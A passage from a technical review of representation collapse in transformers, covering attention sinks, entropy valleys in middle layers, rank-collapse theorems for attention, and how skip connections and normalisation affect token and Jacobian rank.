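The correlation and the proof do not show whether anything else compresses these layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested this by removing one feedforward output in Llama 3 8B. The removal kept the entropy at 0.4–0.5 instead of 0.02 and kept the first token's vector within twice the length of the others. The sink rate fell from 0.85–1.0 to zero.

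Other models build up the long vector in several stages. In Qwen2 7B, the researchers had to remove the contributions of layers 3 and 4, and in Pythia 410M those of layers 0 and 5 to 7. Removing a single stage undid only part of the compression. Sinks responded less predictably than entropy and sometimes remained after the compression was gone.

The paper mixes bits and normalised entropy, so the value of 0.5 after the intervention is hard to interpret. If it means 0.5 bits, one direction still holds at least 89% of the total squared length. Since no token is much longer than the rest at that point, the tokens would have to be nearly parallel, and the intervention would barely have reduced the compression. If 0.5 is instead a fraction of the maximum entropy, many directions remain in use. This second reading fits the researchers' description better, but the paper doesn't confirm it. The contrast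 between 0.02 and 0.5 holds either way, because both values come from the same calculation.

The intervention shows what the long vector does in a trained model, but not that a model needs one during training. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. They measured quality by perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction error in nats (lower is better).

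| Design | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalisation for queries and keys only | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A bounded function of each entry instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention with a learned gate for each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |

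Every variant predicts text at least as well as the standard design. Three of them keep their sinks with far smaller activations, so sinks do not depend on massive activations. The gate lets a model turn attention down directly, and with it the sinks almost vanish too. This fits the idea that models without a gate use sinks to turn attention down. The experiments did not measure matrix entropy. Without a giant row, the theorem no longer implies a valley, so measuring the entropy of these models would show how much of the valley has another cause.

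### What the compressed layers are good for

If the middle layers had lost information, performance should drop on tasks that use their hidden states. Skean and colleagues tested this on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which measures how useful a single vector per text is. The tasks covered classification (10), sentence similarity (9), clustering (6), reranking of search results (4), and judging whether two texts match (3). In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

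Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the 32 tasks on larger GPT-type models. Scores peaked between 25% and 75% of the way through the layers, where they were 10–20% higher than in the early and late layers.

Predicting the next token requires the model's full depth. One study passed each layer's hidden states directly to the unembedding matrix, a technique called the logit lens, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity fell from above 10,000 in early layers to between 10 and 25 in the last layer. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed roughly flat until 40–60% of the depth and then rose sharply. The logit lens can understate a middle layer's performance, because the unembedding matrix is suited to vectors in the form that the last layer produces. To correct for this on the multiple-choice questions, the study also used a small trained map for each layer, and the pattern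 stayed the same.

These results show that hidden states can be useful even when their measured entropy is low, but several findings count against the claim that compression makes them useful. Skean and colleagues found that intermediate layers also had an advantage in BERT, whose entropy stays high throughout, and in Mamba, a non-Transformer model whose entropy curve is fairly flat. Their image models suggest another explanation. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers of a Transformer trained to predict the next patch of an image, but rose all the way to the final layers in four Transformers with other training objectives. The last layers of a model trained to predict the next item may specialise in that prediction, which would make the middle layers look good by comparison.

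The match between low entropy and high scores does not hold in more recent models. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, ran MTEB tasks on every layer of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models specialised for text embeddings. Scores on classification, retrieval and sentence similarity rose in the early layers, dipped or stalled in the intermediate layers, and recovered near the top. The low-entropy layers, at 40–60% of the depth, were among the weak ones. The best scores usually came in the last few layers, though not always in the very last.

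Rizwan and colleagues also tested whether a sentence's vector is closer to that of a paraphrase than to that of a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. The middle layers did worst here too, and simple classifiers had the most trouble identifying the input token from them. One of the embedding models lets every token attend to the whole text, and its entropy stays roughly constant with depth. Its scores show a similar dip, so entropy alone cannot explain the drop in performance.

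In these studies, the last layer is often not the best source of text vectors, but the best layer differs from study to study. The studies used different models, and a range of 25–75% is wide enough to contain a dip at the centre with better layers on both sides. For a particular model, scoring several layers on the task itself is a better way to choose one than picking the layer with the lowest entropy.

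### The three-phase account

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues combine their measurements into a theory called Mix-Compress-Refine, which divides a model's depth into three phases.

| Phase | Depth | What they measured | How they interpret it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix | 0–20% | each token spreads its attention over many others | the model builds up context, and keeps the phase short to prevent tokens from blurring together |
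| Compress | 20–85% | the first token is very long, entropy is low, and many heads attend mainly to the first token | sinks switch mixing off, and the model processes a compact summary |
| Refine | 85–100% | token lengths become similar, entropy rises, and heads attend to the same or the previous token | the model adds the token-specific detail that prediction needs |

The phase boundaries vary between models. In some models the first phase is a single layer, and the other tokens' vectors begin to lengthen at 40–60% of the depth, long before the third phase starts. The shift to nearby tokens occurs only in models with rotary position embeddings, which encode position by rotating queries and keys. Bloom 1.7B, which lacks them, returns to broad mixing at the end.

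The measurements are solid, and so is the evidence that the long vector lowers the entropy and supports the sinks in the Llama 3 8B experiment. The purposes in the right-hand column are hypotheses. The claim that text embeddings benefit from compression is especially hard to reconcile with the theorem. The entropy is low because of one token whose content hardly varies from text to text, so the entropy carries little information about the tokens that hold the content. If those tokens are still spread over many directions, the model has not compressed their features into a few dimensions. The next-token results are compatible with the theory, but they would also fit any model that approaches its answer gradually.

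### Checking whether a low reading comes from one token

A low reading can be checked by computing the same statistic three times on the same hidden states: with all rows as they are, without the first token's row, and with every row scaled to unit length. The first token must stay in the text while the model runs, because deleting it would make the next token the first one, and nearly any token in that position develops massive activations.

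The table gives the effective rank, computed from squared singular values, of three artificial layers of 512 tokens. A "long" token is again 226 times the length of an ordinary token, and a "distinct" token is perpendicular to all others.

| Layer | All rows | Without the first row | Rows at unit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token long, all tokens distinct | 1.1 | 511 | 512 |
| First token and four full stops long and parallel, the rest distinct | 1.03 | 1.03 | 504 |
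| All tokens parallel and equally long | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If both corrected readings rise a lot, the first token caused the low rank. If only the scaled reading rises, the cause is several long tokens, which can be found by listing the row lengths. If all three readings stay low, the tokens are nearly parallel, as in the networks that Hofmann and Mäder collapsed by weakening the skip connections. Real tokens share some directions, so even a healthy layer will have a measured rank well below 511.

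The correction can reverse the ranking of layers. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) measured the unmodified Qwen3-0.6B (width 1,024) on about 31,000 tokens from 256 texts.

| Statistic | Layer 14 of 28, raw | Layer 14, rows scaled | Last layer, raw | Last layer, rows scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in the largest direction | 99.5% | 5.8% | 13.4% | 13.1% |
| Effective rank, squared singular values | 1.06 | 309 | 193 | 192 |
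| RankMe, unsquared singular values | 120 | 718 | 771 | 765 |

Before scaling, layer 14 looks completely collapsed compared with the last layer. After scaling, layer 14 has the higher effective rank, while the last layer's values hardly change. Because the matrix pools many texts, these values measure variety across the whole sample, not within one prompt.

Reports about Llama 3 8B may also conflict because some matrices include the first token and others don't. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that the model's activations never exceed 30–40 and that, like some other models, it needs hundreds of directions to explain most of the variance at every depth. Qwen2.5-1.5B, with activations of around 8,000, needs only one or two in the middle layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, however, found a very large first token and near-zero entropy in Llama 3 8B. Both results can be right if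 the matrix in *Model Internal Sleuthing* left out the marker that Llama 3 places at the start of a text.

Scaling token vectors to equal length does not restore the rank of every layer. Tai (2025), in *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models*, studied Evo-1, a model trained on DNA sequences. The effective rank rose until layers 9 and 10 and fell sharply at layer 11, where a few tokens dominated the total vector length. The variety of angles between tokens collapsed at the same layer. Angles do not depend on length, so the long vectors cannot fully explain the drop. Tai used the vectors from layer 10 to predict antibiotic resistance.

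Scaling rows to equal length can also distort a measurement when some rows are close to zero, because it enlarges them. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026) reports that 485 near-zero rows in GLM-4.7's input embedding table share one direction, and that scaling turned them into a single point, which lowered the estimated dimension. The same could happen with hidden states, so it is worth checking the shortest rows as well as the longest.

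## How attention makes tokens alike and stalls training

Attention can make the tokens themselves more alike, whereas a single token with a long vector only makes a layer look collapsed. Dong and colleagues proved in 2021 that tokens converge in networks made only of attention layers. Later work has covered skip connections, normalisation, attention masks and long texts, and an analysis from November 2026 is aimed at trained models.

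### Why the pull gets stronger

Each attention output is a weighted average of value vectors. If every token gives some weight to every other token, the outputs lie closer together than the values did, and the next layer brings them closer still. With fixed weights, the distances shrink by a roughly constant factor per layer.

In a Transformer the weights depend on the tokens, and this speeds up the process. Write the vector of token *i* as $x_i = m + r_i$, where *m* is common to all tokens and $r_i$ is what remains. Apart from a constant, the score that token *i* gives token *j* is $x_i^\top W x_j$, where *W* combines the query and key weights. Multiplying out gives

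$$x_i^\top W x_j = m^\top W m + r_i^\top W m + m^\top W r_j + r_i^\top W r_j$$

If each token's vector is a shared part $m$ plus a remainder $r_i$, the attention score of token *i* for token *j* is $(m + r_i)^\top W (m + r_j)$, which expands into four terms. The terms $m^\top W m$ and $r_i^\top W m$ do not depend on *j*, so they add the same number to all of token *i*'s scores and do not change its softmax weights. The term $m^\top W r_j$ raises or lowers the weight of token *j* in the same way for every receiving token. Only $r_i^\top W r_j$ lets two tokens distribute their attention differently, and because it contains two remainders, it falls to a quarter when the remainders halve.

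If two tokens had the same attention weights, they would receive the same average and be identical after one layer. Their outputs can differ only if both their weights and the value vectors differ. The differences in weights shrink with the square of the remainders, and the differences between values shrink in proportion to them. The differences between outputs therefore shrink with the cube, so halving the remainders cuts them to about an eighth. As $m^\top W r_j$ also shrinks, attention approaches equal weight for every token.

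### The 2021 theorem

The theorem covers networks without skip connections or feedforward blocks, in which every token can attend to every other. Let $R_0$ be the input matrix minus the closest matrix whose rows are all identical, and $R_L$ the same remainder after *L* layers. For one head per layer,

$$\lVert R_L \rVert \;\le\; c^{\,(3^L-1)/2}\; \lVert R_0 \rVert^{\,3^L}, \qquad c = \frac{4\beta}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

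Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $\beta$ bounds the size of the weights in every layer. The size of *R* is the square root of the product of its largest column sum and its largest row sum, where both sums are of absolute values. With *H* heads per layer, *c* becomes *H* times as large.

The exponents come from applying the cubic rule repeatedly. A distance *r* becomes at most $c r^3$ after one layer, $c^4 r^9$ after two and $c^{13} r^{27}$ after three. With *c* = 1 and a starting distance of 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, about 0.002 after two and about $7 \times 10^{-9}$ after three.

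In the original theorem, the closeness of the tokens itself drives the collapse. Some later papers restate the theorem in a form that loses this mechanism. Kalvakolanu (2026), in *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention*, gives the bound as $(4\beta)^{3^L}$ times the starting distance to the first power. With $4\beta = 1$ and a starting distance of 0.5, that bound stays at 0.5 at every depth.

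The bound shrinks only if the starting distance is below $1/\sqrt{c}$. With *c* = 1 and a starting distance of 2, the bound grows to 8 and then 512, so it doesn't guarantee that tokens become alike. Realistic inputs have large starting distances because the measure adds up all the entries. If a 128-token text in 768 dimensions has remainders of 0.1 in every entry, the starting distance is 31, and *c* would have to be below 0.001 for the bound to shrink.

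The evidence for inputs of ordinary size is therefore experimental. Dong and colleagues ran 32 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens through BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, before and after training. Once they removed the skip connections, all three models collapsed within a few layers. The feedforward blocks did not visibly slow the collapse, but the test may understate their effect in the trained models, where they received inputs unlike any in training. The constants also matter. In a toy model that applied one attention layer repeatedly, convergence became hardly observable as the width rose from 32 to 128.

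Their result on skip connections is much weaker than the main theorem. They proved that infinitely many weight settings avoid collapse, but their example sets all value weights to zero, so the network just copies its input. The result doesn't show whether networks with ordinary weights avoid collapse.

### A two-token example

Two tokens and fixed attention are enough to show what a skip connection changes. Let each token give weight 0.6 to itself and 0.4 to the other, and let the value vectors equal the hidden states. Write the tokens as $m + d$ and $m - d$. The output for the first is

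$$0.6\,(m+d) + 0.4\,(m-d) = m + 0.2\,d$$

Attention keeps the common part *m* and cuts the difference *d* to a fifth of its length. A skip connection adds the input back, which gives $2m + 1.2d$. If the network first multiplies the attention output by $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.316$, the sum is $1.316m + 1.063d$. The table tracks the length of *d* relative to that of *m*.

| Design | Factor for *m* | Factor for *d* | Relative difference, per layer | After ten layers |
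|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skip connection | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0000001 |
| Skip connection | 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.006 |
| Skip connection, attention output scaled by $1/\sqrt{10}$ | 1.316 | 1.063 | 0.81 | 0.12 |

With a skip connection, the difference between the tokens grows in absolute terms, but the part they share grows faster, so the relative difference shrinks. The relative difference matters more to the next layer because normalisation rescales each token before attention. In this example, skip connections slow the merging and a weaker attention branch slows it further, but neither stops it.

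### Why training stalls

Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, showed that collapse at the start of training stops the query and key weights from receiving a gradient. Suppose all tokens have the same vector *x*. The attention weights sum to one, so the head's output is the value vector of *x* whatever those weights are. Changing the query or key weights therefore doesn't change the output. The gradient of the loss with respect to them is zero, and training cannot teach the head where to attend. The value weights still receive a gradient, since changing them changes the output.

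The query gradient shrinks gradually as tokens become more alike. Let $\rho$ be the average correlation between tokens, which is 1 when they are perfectly aligned, and $n$ the number of tokens. In a simplified setting with random Gaussian tokens, the squared size of the query gradient is proportional to $(1-\rho)^2$, and that of the value gradient to $1 + \rho(n-1)$. With 100 tokens, raising $\rho$ from 0 to 0.9 cuts the query gradient to a tenth of its size and makes the value gradient 9.5 times as large.

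They also proved that unscaled skip connections do not keep an untrained network out of this region. The proof assumes uniform attention, no normalisation and linear activations in the feedforward blocks. If the network adds the attention and feedforward outputs to the residual stream without scaling them, $\rho$ tends to 1 as layers accumulate. If it first multiplies them by a factor proportional to $1/\sqrt{L}$, where *L* is the number of layers, $\rho$ stays below 1 at any depth unless the tokens start out perfectly aligned. By their formulas, 100 tokens that start at a correlation of 0.5 reach 0.999 after ten unscaled layers, but with the factor $1/\sqrt{L}$ they end at 0.73 even in an infinitely deep network.

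This protection depends on random weights. In the two-token example, every layer pushes *m* in the same direction, so the lengths add up. Random value weights send each layer's output in a new direction, so the squared lengths add up instead and the common part grows more slowly. With random weights, the scaled design keeps a relative difference of about 0.63 after ten layers, compared with 0.12 in the table. At 100 layers, with a factor of $1/\sqrt{100}$, the relative difference is 0.62 with random weights and 0.0005 when the value vectors equal the hidden states. The theorem therefore describes the start of training and gives no guarantee once the value weights are aligned across layers.

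Noci and colleagues trained German-to-English translation models and found that deeper networks started with more similar tokens and had more trouble escaping that state. They compared two optimisers on models with six encoder and six decoder layers. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam divides each step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, which compensates for gradients that are small but not zero. Scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations (higher is better).

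| Training method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| SGD, normalisation after each block | 31.36 |
| SGD, no normalisation, outputs scaled by $1/\sqrt{L}$ | 32.79 |
| The same, with a multiplier on the attention scores | 35.69 |
| Adam, normalisation after each block | 35.39 |

The multiplier, which enlarges the query and key gradients, accounts for about two thirds of the improvement under SGD. This supports the idea that the query and key weights were learning too slowly. However, the test used one small task, and the network without a multiplier differed from the baseline in two ways.

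### Attention masks

The proof from 2021 needs every token to attend to every other, which is not the case in GPT-type models. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, closed this gap for networks of attention alone. Their theorem requires bounded weights and at least one token whose content can reach all the others, directly or through intermediate tokens in later layers. The distance between tokens is then at most

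$$C\,(1-\epsilon^{\,r})^{\,t/r}$$

after *t* layers. Here $\epsilon$ is the smallest weight that any token gives to a token it may attend to, *r* is the number of layers that the content needs to reach everyone, and *C* is a constant. This is ordinary exponential decay, slower than the 2021 bound.

In a GPT-type model the first token reaches all the others in one layer, so *r* = 1. If each token attends only to its immediate neighbours, *r* is 64 for a 128-token text. With $\epsilon$ = 0.1, the bound falls by 10% per layer for *r* = 1 and by only 0.5% for *r* = 2. On 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts, Wu and colleagues found that representations in attention-only BERT-type networks collapsed under all four masks they tried, but more slowly under the local ones.

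In GPT-type models, the first token receives nothing from later tokens, so the theorem implies that all tokens approach a vector that depends on the first token alone. If every text starts with the same marker, a deep enough network of pure attention would end up with the same vector for every text.

### Whether normalisation matters

Dong and colleagues argued that layer normalisation plays no role in collapse. They treated it as dividing each column of the representation matrix by a number, which cannot raise the rank. Layer normalisation actually divides each row, which is one token's vector, by its own number.

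Wu and colleagues used the correct form and obtained two opposite results, depending on the value weights. If the value matrices are orthogonal (they rotate or reflect vectors without stretching them), the tokens still converge exponentially to one point. Other value matrices can keep them apart. Take two tokens in two dimensions, and let the first attend only to itself and the second equally to both. Let the value weights turn $(p, q)$ into $(p, 2p + q)$, and let normalisation scale every vector to length 1. The first token settles at $(0, 1)$ or $(0, -1)$. Suppose it settles at $(0, 1)$ and the second token is at $(-0.5, -0.87)$. One layer does the following:

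1. Attention averages the two tokens, which gives $(-0.25, 0.07)$.
2. The value weights turn this into $(-0.25, -0.43)$.
3. Normalisation doubles its length and returns the token to $(-0.5, -0.87)$.

The tokens stay 150 degrees apart forever. Without normalisation, the second token would converge to the first. Wu and colleagues proved that such resting states exist, for suitable weights, at every rank from one to full, but in simulations only a fairly small range of inputs led to them.

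In April 2026, Cirrincione reached an apparently contrary conclusion, that layer normalisation is exactly neutral and neither causes nor prevents collapse. The two results concern different quantities. Cirrincione compares the exact rank before and after one normalisation step. In the two-token example, the exact rank is two at every layer with or without normalisation, because the attention and value matrices are invertible. Yet the tokens merge in one network and stay apart in the other, so the preservation of exact rank does not show that normalisation is irrelevant.

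Part of the neutrality theorem is also wrong as stated. It holds for the rank of the matrix, but Cirrincione extends it to the number of independent directions in which tokens differ, where it can fail. For example, three tokens can meet all of the theorem's conditions and lie, after mean subtraction, on a line that does not pass through the origin. Dividing each by its standard deviation gives them the same length, which puts them on a circle. A line meets a circle in at most two points, so the tokens now differ in two independent directions instead of one.

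The same paper argues that skip connections generically prevent collapse, again measured by exact rank. This does not conflict with the result of Noci and colleagues, because tokens with a correlation of 0.999 can still have full exact rank. Skip connections cannot separate tokens that are already identical, because each token adds the same average to the same vector.

### Whether value weights can reverse the pull

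Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, showed that tokens need not become alike in a network with skip connections. They analysed a network that applies the same attention matrix *A* and value weights *H* at every layer. For each pair of eigenvalues, $\lambda^A$ of *A* and $\lambda^H$ of *H*, each layer multiplies the corresponding pattern in the tokens by $1 + \lambda^H \lambda^A$. After many layers, the pattern with the largest factor dominates. Tokens become alike if that factor comes from the largest eigenvalue of *A*, which is 1 and corresponds to the part that all tokens share.

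In the two-token example, the eigenvalues of the attention matrix are 1 for the common part and 0.2 for the difference. If the value weights multiply every vector by *h*, each layer multiplies the common part by $1 + h$ and the difference by $1 + 0.2h$. With *h* = 1, these factors are 2 and 1.2, as in the table. With *h* = −0.5, they are 0.5 and 0.9, so the difference relative to the common part grows by 80% per layer. This relative difference grows for any *h* between −1.67 and 0. A trained model's attention and weights change from layer to layer, so the theorem shows what is possible but doesn't predict what a given model does.

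The strength of the skip connection matters for the same reason. *Lambda-Skip Connections* (Arangath Joseph, Zeilinger and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the skip path by a number $\lambda$ and proves that a large enough $\lambda$ prevents collapse over any fixed number of layers. The condition is extremely conservative. For 100 tokens and an orthogonal value matrix of width 768, it requires a $\lambda$ of about 5,100 to guarantee that each layer keeps 90% of the squared spread.

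Much smaller values were enough in their experiments. They took Mamba-2, a language model that uses a recurrent block in place of attention, and replaced its gates with a plain skip connection. The tokens collapsed when the skip connection had its usual strength of 1, but not at sufficiently large positive or negative strengths. The model had been trained with gates, so this is weak evidence about models trained with plain skip connections.

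### Collapse with longer texts

The results so far concern adding layers, whereas Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, studied lengthening the text. In an untrained layer whose input tokens are perpendicular to one another, the attention matrix for *T* tokens equals a uniform matrix with entries 1/*T* plus a random part. As *T* grows, the attention matrix's largest singular value tends to 1, while the next one shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. They proved that the stable rank of the output's Gram matrix falls to 1 as the text grows, which they describe as the tokens converging to a single point.

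That description is too strong for a single layer. The eigenvalues of the Gram matrix are squared singular values, and its stable rank squares them again, so weaker directions contribute almost nothing to the statistic. If the attention scores vary like standard normal numbers, the part that all output tokens share makes up only about 37% of their squared length, however long the text is, and the average cosine similarity between two outputs is about 0.37.

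Perpendicular inputs are a special case because they have no shared component for averaging to preserve. If the inputs instead have a cosine similarity of 0.2 with one another and the attention weights are still random, averaging keeps the shared component and shrinks the rest. The output similarity is then 0.94 for 100 tokens and 0.99 for 1,000. Because the first layer's outputs are already similar to one another, a longer text makes the tokens more alike from the second layer on.

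Nait Saada and colleagues also found that, in untrained BERT-type models, the stable rank fell as text length increased and as depth increased. In their own test networks, it fell with text length even when they added normalisation and skip connections. Subtracting 1/*T* from every attention weight reversed the trend with text length, which supports their explanation. They did not study training. They also point out that the uniform attention assumed by Noci and colleagues presupposes this form of collapse.

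### What is known about trained models

Most of these theorems describe random or specially chosen weights. In *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (November 2026), Li and Yao propose a model of attention in trained networks. They replace the matrix of attention scores with a diagonal matrix of its singular values in descending order, then apply softmax. The model assumes that a few of these values (*k* of them) are large enough to dominate the softmax and that the rest are small.

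If tokens can attend in both directions, the stable rank of the attention matrix approaches *k* + 1, however long the text. In GPT-type models, the stable rank grows with the logarithm of the text length. The difference appears even when all attention scores are zero. With attention in both directions, each token then averages the whole text, so every row of the matrix is the same and the rank is one. In a GPT-type model, each token averages only the text up to its own position, so the rows differ.

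The match with real models is partial. For GPT-2, the average gap between the singular values of real and modelled attention matrices fell from a median of 0.30 at 64 tokens to 0.09 at 1,024. Most singular values are small in both, however, which makes this test easy to pass. Measures that depend on the largest values disagree widely at 1,024 tokens:

| Median over GPT-2 heads | Real attention | Modelled attention |
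|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 1.18 | 27.51 |
| Effective rank, unsquared singular values | 314 | 95 |

Attention sinks are a likely reason. If every token puts all its attention on the first one, the largest singular value of a 1,024-token attention matrix is 32, but in the model for GPT-type attention it cannot exceed 2.24. Li and Yao say they have not proved that their results apply to real score matrices, and they give a counterexample: two score matrices with the same singular values that produce attention matrices of different rank. They also analyze only the attention matrix of a single head, without skip connections or value weights, so their results do not show whether the hidden states of a trained model become alike.

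## How feedforward layers lose rank and skip connections restore it

A feedforward block processes each token separately, so it cannot mix tokens as attention does, but it can still discard differences within a token's vector. This lowers the effective rank of the Jacobian, so the gradient reaches the early blocks along only a few directions. In July 2026, Everett worked out how each part of the feedforward block affects this rank in untrained networks.

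### Why stacked layers lose rank

Take a network without skip connections, in which each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$ and then applies an activation, a nonlinear function of each entry. The Jacobian of one layer is $DW$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the activation's slopes. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of $L$ layers is the product

$$D_L W_L \cdots D_2 W_2\, D_1 W_1$$

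If one layer maps a direction to zero, no later layer can bring it back, so the exact rank of a product of layers cannot exceed the lowest rank among them. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) lists this rule alongside one for sums, whose rank can be as high as the sum of the ranks of their parts. A skip connection helps because it adds a second path to the product, and the resulting sum can have a higher rank than the product alone.

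Effective rank follows the product rule less strictly, because a later layer can undo an earlier layer's unevenness. If one layer halves the first of two directions and the next layer halves the second, the product scales both equally and the effective rank returns to two. Random layers rarely cancel out like this, and their unevenness usually compounds. In the extreme case, ten layers that all halve the same direction leave it about a thousand times weaker than the other.

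The activation function makes some loss of rank unavoidable. ReLU sets negative entries to zero, so its slope is 0 for about half of its inputs and 1 for the rest. The zeros in $D$, the diagonal matrix of these slopes, remove directions from the Jacobian. A linear activation has the same slope everywhere and removes nothing, but a stack of linear layers can only compute what a single matrix computes. A ReLU network can compute more because the positions of the zeros in $D$ depend on the input.

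A plain network keeps its rank only if every layer's singular values stay close to one, a condition called dynamical isometry. This requires orthogonal weight matrices and an activation whose slope has a nearly constant magnitude. Nearly linear activations meet this requirement but add little expressive power. Activations like the absolute value also meet it, but they make the representations of different inputs more alike.

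### The sawtooth

Everett built networks of 48 feedforward blocks with random weights, ReLU activations, a model width of 256 and a hidden width of 1,024. She measured the effective rank of the Jacobian from the input to each block and averaged it over 12 random draws.

Without skip connections, the rank collapsed. With a skip around every block, it declined smoothly. With one skip around each group of four blocks, the rank fell within the group and jumped up again where the skip rejoined.

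To see why, let $A$ be the Jacobian up to the start of a group of four blocks and $B$ the Jacobian of the group itself. Just before the skip rejoins, the accumulated Jacobian is $BA$, which lacks whatever $B$ has removed. Adding the skip gives

$$(I + B)A = A + BA$$

The term $A$ still contains every direction that was present before the group. The skip connection therefore makes up for rank lost within the group, but it cannot restore rank lost earlier, because $A$ is a factor of the whole expression. It also doesn't fully restore effective rank, because $BA$ strengthens a few directions more than the rest.

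### The branch-to-skip ratio

A block with a skip connection adds its own output, the branch, to the residual stream, often after multiplying it by a number $\beta$. The block's Jacobian is $I + \beta J$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the branch. Everett defines the branch-to-skip ratio as the size of the second term divided by the size of the first, where size means the square root of the sum of squared entries:

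$$r = \frac{\lVert \beta J \rVert}{\lVert I \rVert} = \sqrt{p}\;\beta\,\alpha^M$$

Here $\alpha$ is the scale of the initial weights (1 is the standard setting), $M$ is the number of weight matrices in the branch, and $p$ is the activation's average squared slope, which is ½ for ReLU. The formula holds when the stream's entries have a typical size of 1. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the ratio is 0.71. Before training, ReLU networks without bias terms that have the same $\beta\alpha^M$ compute the same function, so they also have the same rank.

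Multiplying out the 48 factors $(I + \beta J)$ gives $2^{48}$ terms, one for each path that takes either the branch or the skip at every block. A path through $k$ branches has a weight proportional to $(\beta\alpha^M)^k$. A path loses rank in every branch it passes through, so the path that takes every skip loses none.

A small ratio preserves rank because short paths dominate. However, each block then receives a gradient that mostly reflects its own direct effect on the output. The network behaves like many shallow networks added together, and training does little to make its blocks build on one another. In the 48-block network, paths through three blocks contributed most to the Jacobian at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 1/\sqrt{48}$, the pure skip path contributed most, and the rank barely fell with depth.

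Deeper networks need a smaller ratio because they contain more paths. Before training, the outputs of different paths point in nearly unrelated directions, so their sum grows with the square root of the number of paths. The rank therefore depends on $\beta\alpha^M\sqrt{L}$. Keeping the rank fixed required $\beta\alpha^M$ to scale as $L^{-0.50}$, which matches the scaling Noci and colleagues derived for keeping token representations distinct in attention.

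### Why Post-Norm collapses and Pre-Norm levels off

The original Transformer normalised the residual stream after each addition, a design called Post-Norm. Most current models use Pre-Norm, which normalises only the input to each branch:

$$\text{Post-Norm: } h_{\ell} = \text{Norm}\big(h_{\ell-1} + f(h_{\ell-1})\big) \qquad \text{Pre-Norm: } h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + f\big(\text{Norm}(h_{\ell-1})\big)$$

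In Pre-Norm, every branch adds an output of roughly constant size, so the stream grows. For ReLU, the stream's mean squared entry after $\ell$ blocks is about $1 + \ell/2$. The normalisation divides by this growing size, so a given change in the stream affects the next branch less and less, and the ratio falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. Post-Norm resets the stream to its standard size after every block, which keeps the ratio at 0.71.

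The table applies these formulas to ReLU blocks with $\alpha = \beta = 1$. The average path is computed by weighting each path by its squared size, assuming that the Jacobians of different blocks are uncorrelated.

| Number of blocks | Ratio in last block, Pre-Norm | Ratio in last block, Post-Norm | Branches on average path, Pre-Norm | Branches on average path, Post-Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 1.8 | 4 |
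| 48 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 3.0 | 16 |
| 384 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 5.0 | 128 |

In Post-Norm, the average path passes through a third of all blocks, and each one lowers the rank. In Pre-Norm, the average path hardly gets longer as the network deepens, so the rank levels off.

Normalisation removes the gradient's component along the stream vector, and in Post-Norm every path goes through this step, but Everett's experiments rule out this removal as the main cause of the collapse. A network without any normalisation lost rank as fast as Post-Norm did, because a ReLU branch scales with its input and the ratio stays constant there too. When she changed the normalisation so that it still rescaled the stream but no longer removed this component, the rank changed by at most 0.4% of its maximum.

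Vanishing gradients do not explain the collapse in these untrained networks either, because the gradient keeps its average size. Each Post-Norm block multiplies the average squared gradient by 1 + ½, and the normalisation divides it by the same factor. The gradient does, however, concentrate in fewer and fewer directions.

Trained models depart somewhat from these assumptions. In GPT-2, the Jacobians of different feedforward blocks are uncorrelated before training, but after training their average cosine similarity is 0.18 in GPT-2 Small and 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium. The residual stream also grows faster with depth than in an untrained network, which lowers the ratio further. Training thus seems to move Pre-Norm models further from collapse and make them behave more like an ensemble of shallow networks.

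Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, found similar signs in language models. In the Pythia models, the middle layers each turned a token's hidden state by a small, similar angle that shrank roughly in proportion to 1/depth, and successive updates were only weakly correlated. They also fitted a formula to about 200 losses from the Chinchilla models. The part of the loss that depends on depth fell as depth to the power −1.2 ± 0.3, while averaging over independent errors predicts an exponent of −1.

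The exponent alone is not conclusive, because small networks that Liu and colleagues trained to imitate a smooth step-by-step process also had an exponent near −1 before training had finished. Composition may also help less with next-token prediction than with other tasks. Everett cites synthetic multi-step reasoning tasks on which deeper Transformers outperform wider ones of equal or larger size.

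### Why the block has two weight matrices

The ratio governs the Jacobian, but the hidden states can collapse in a different way. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so each block with a single weight matrix, $h + \text{ReLU}(Wh)$, adds a positive average to every entry of the residual stream. The averages from different blocks share a component along the direction in which every entry is equal.

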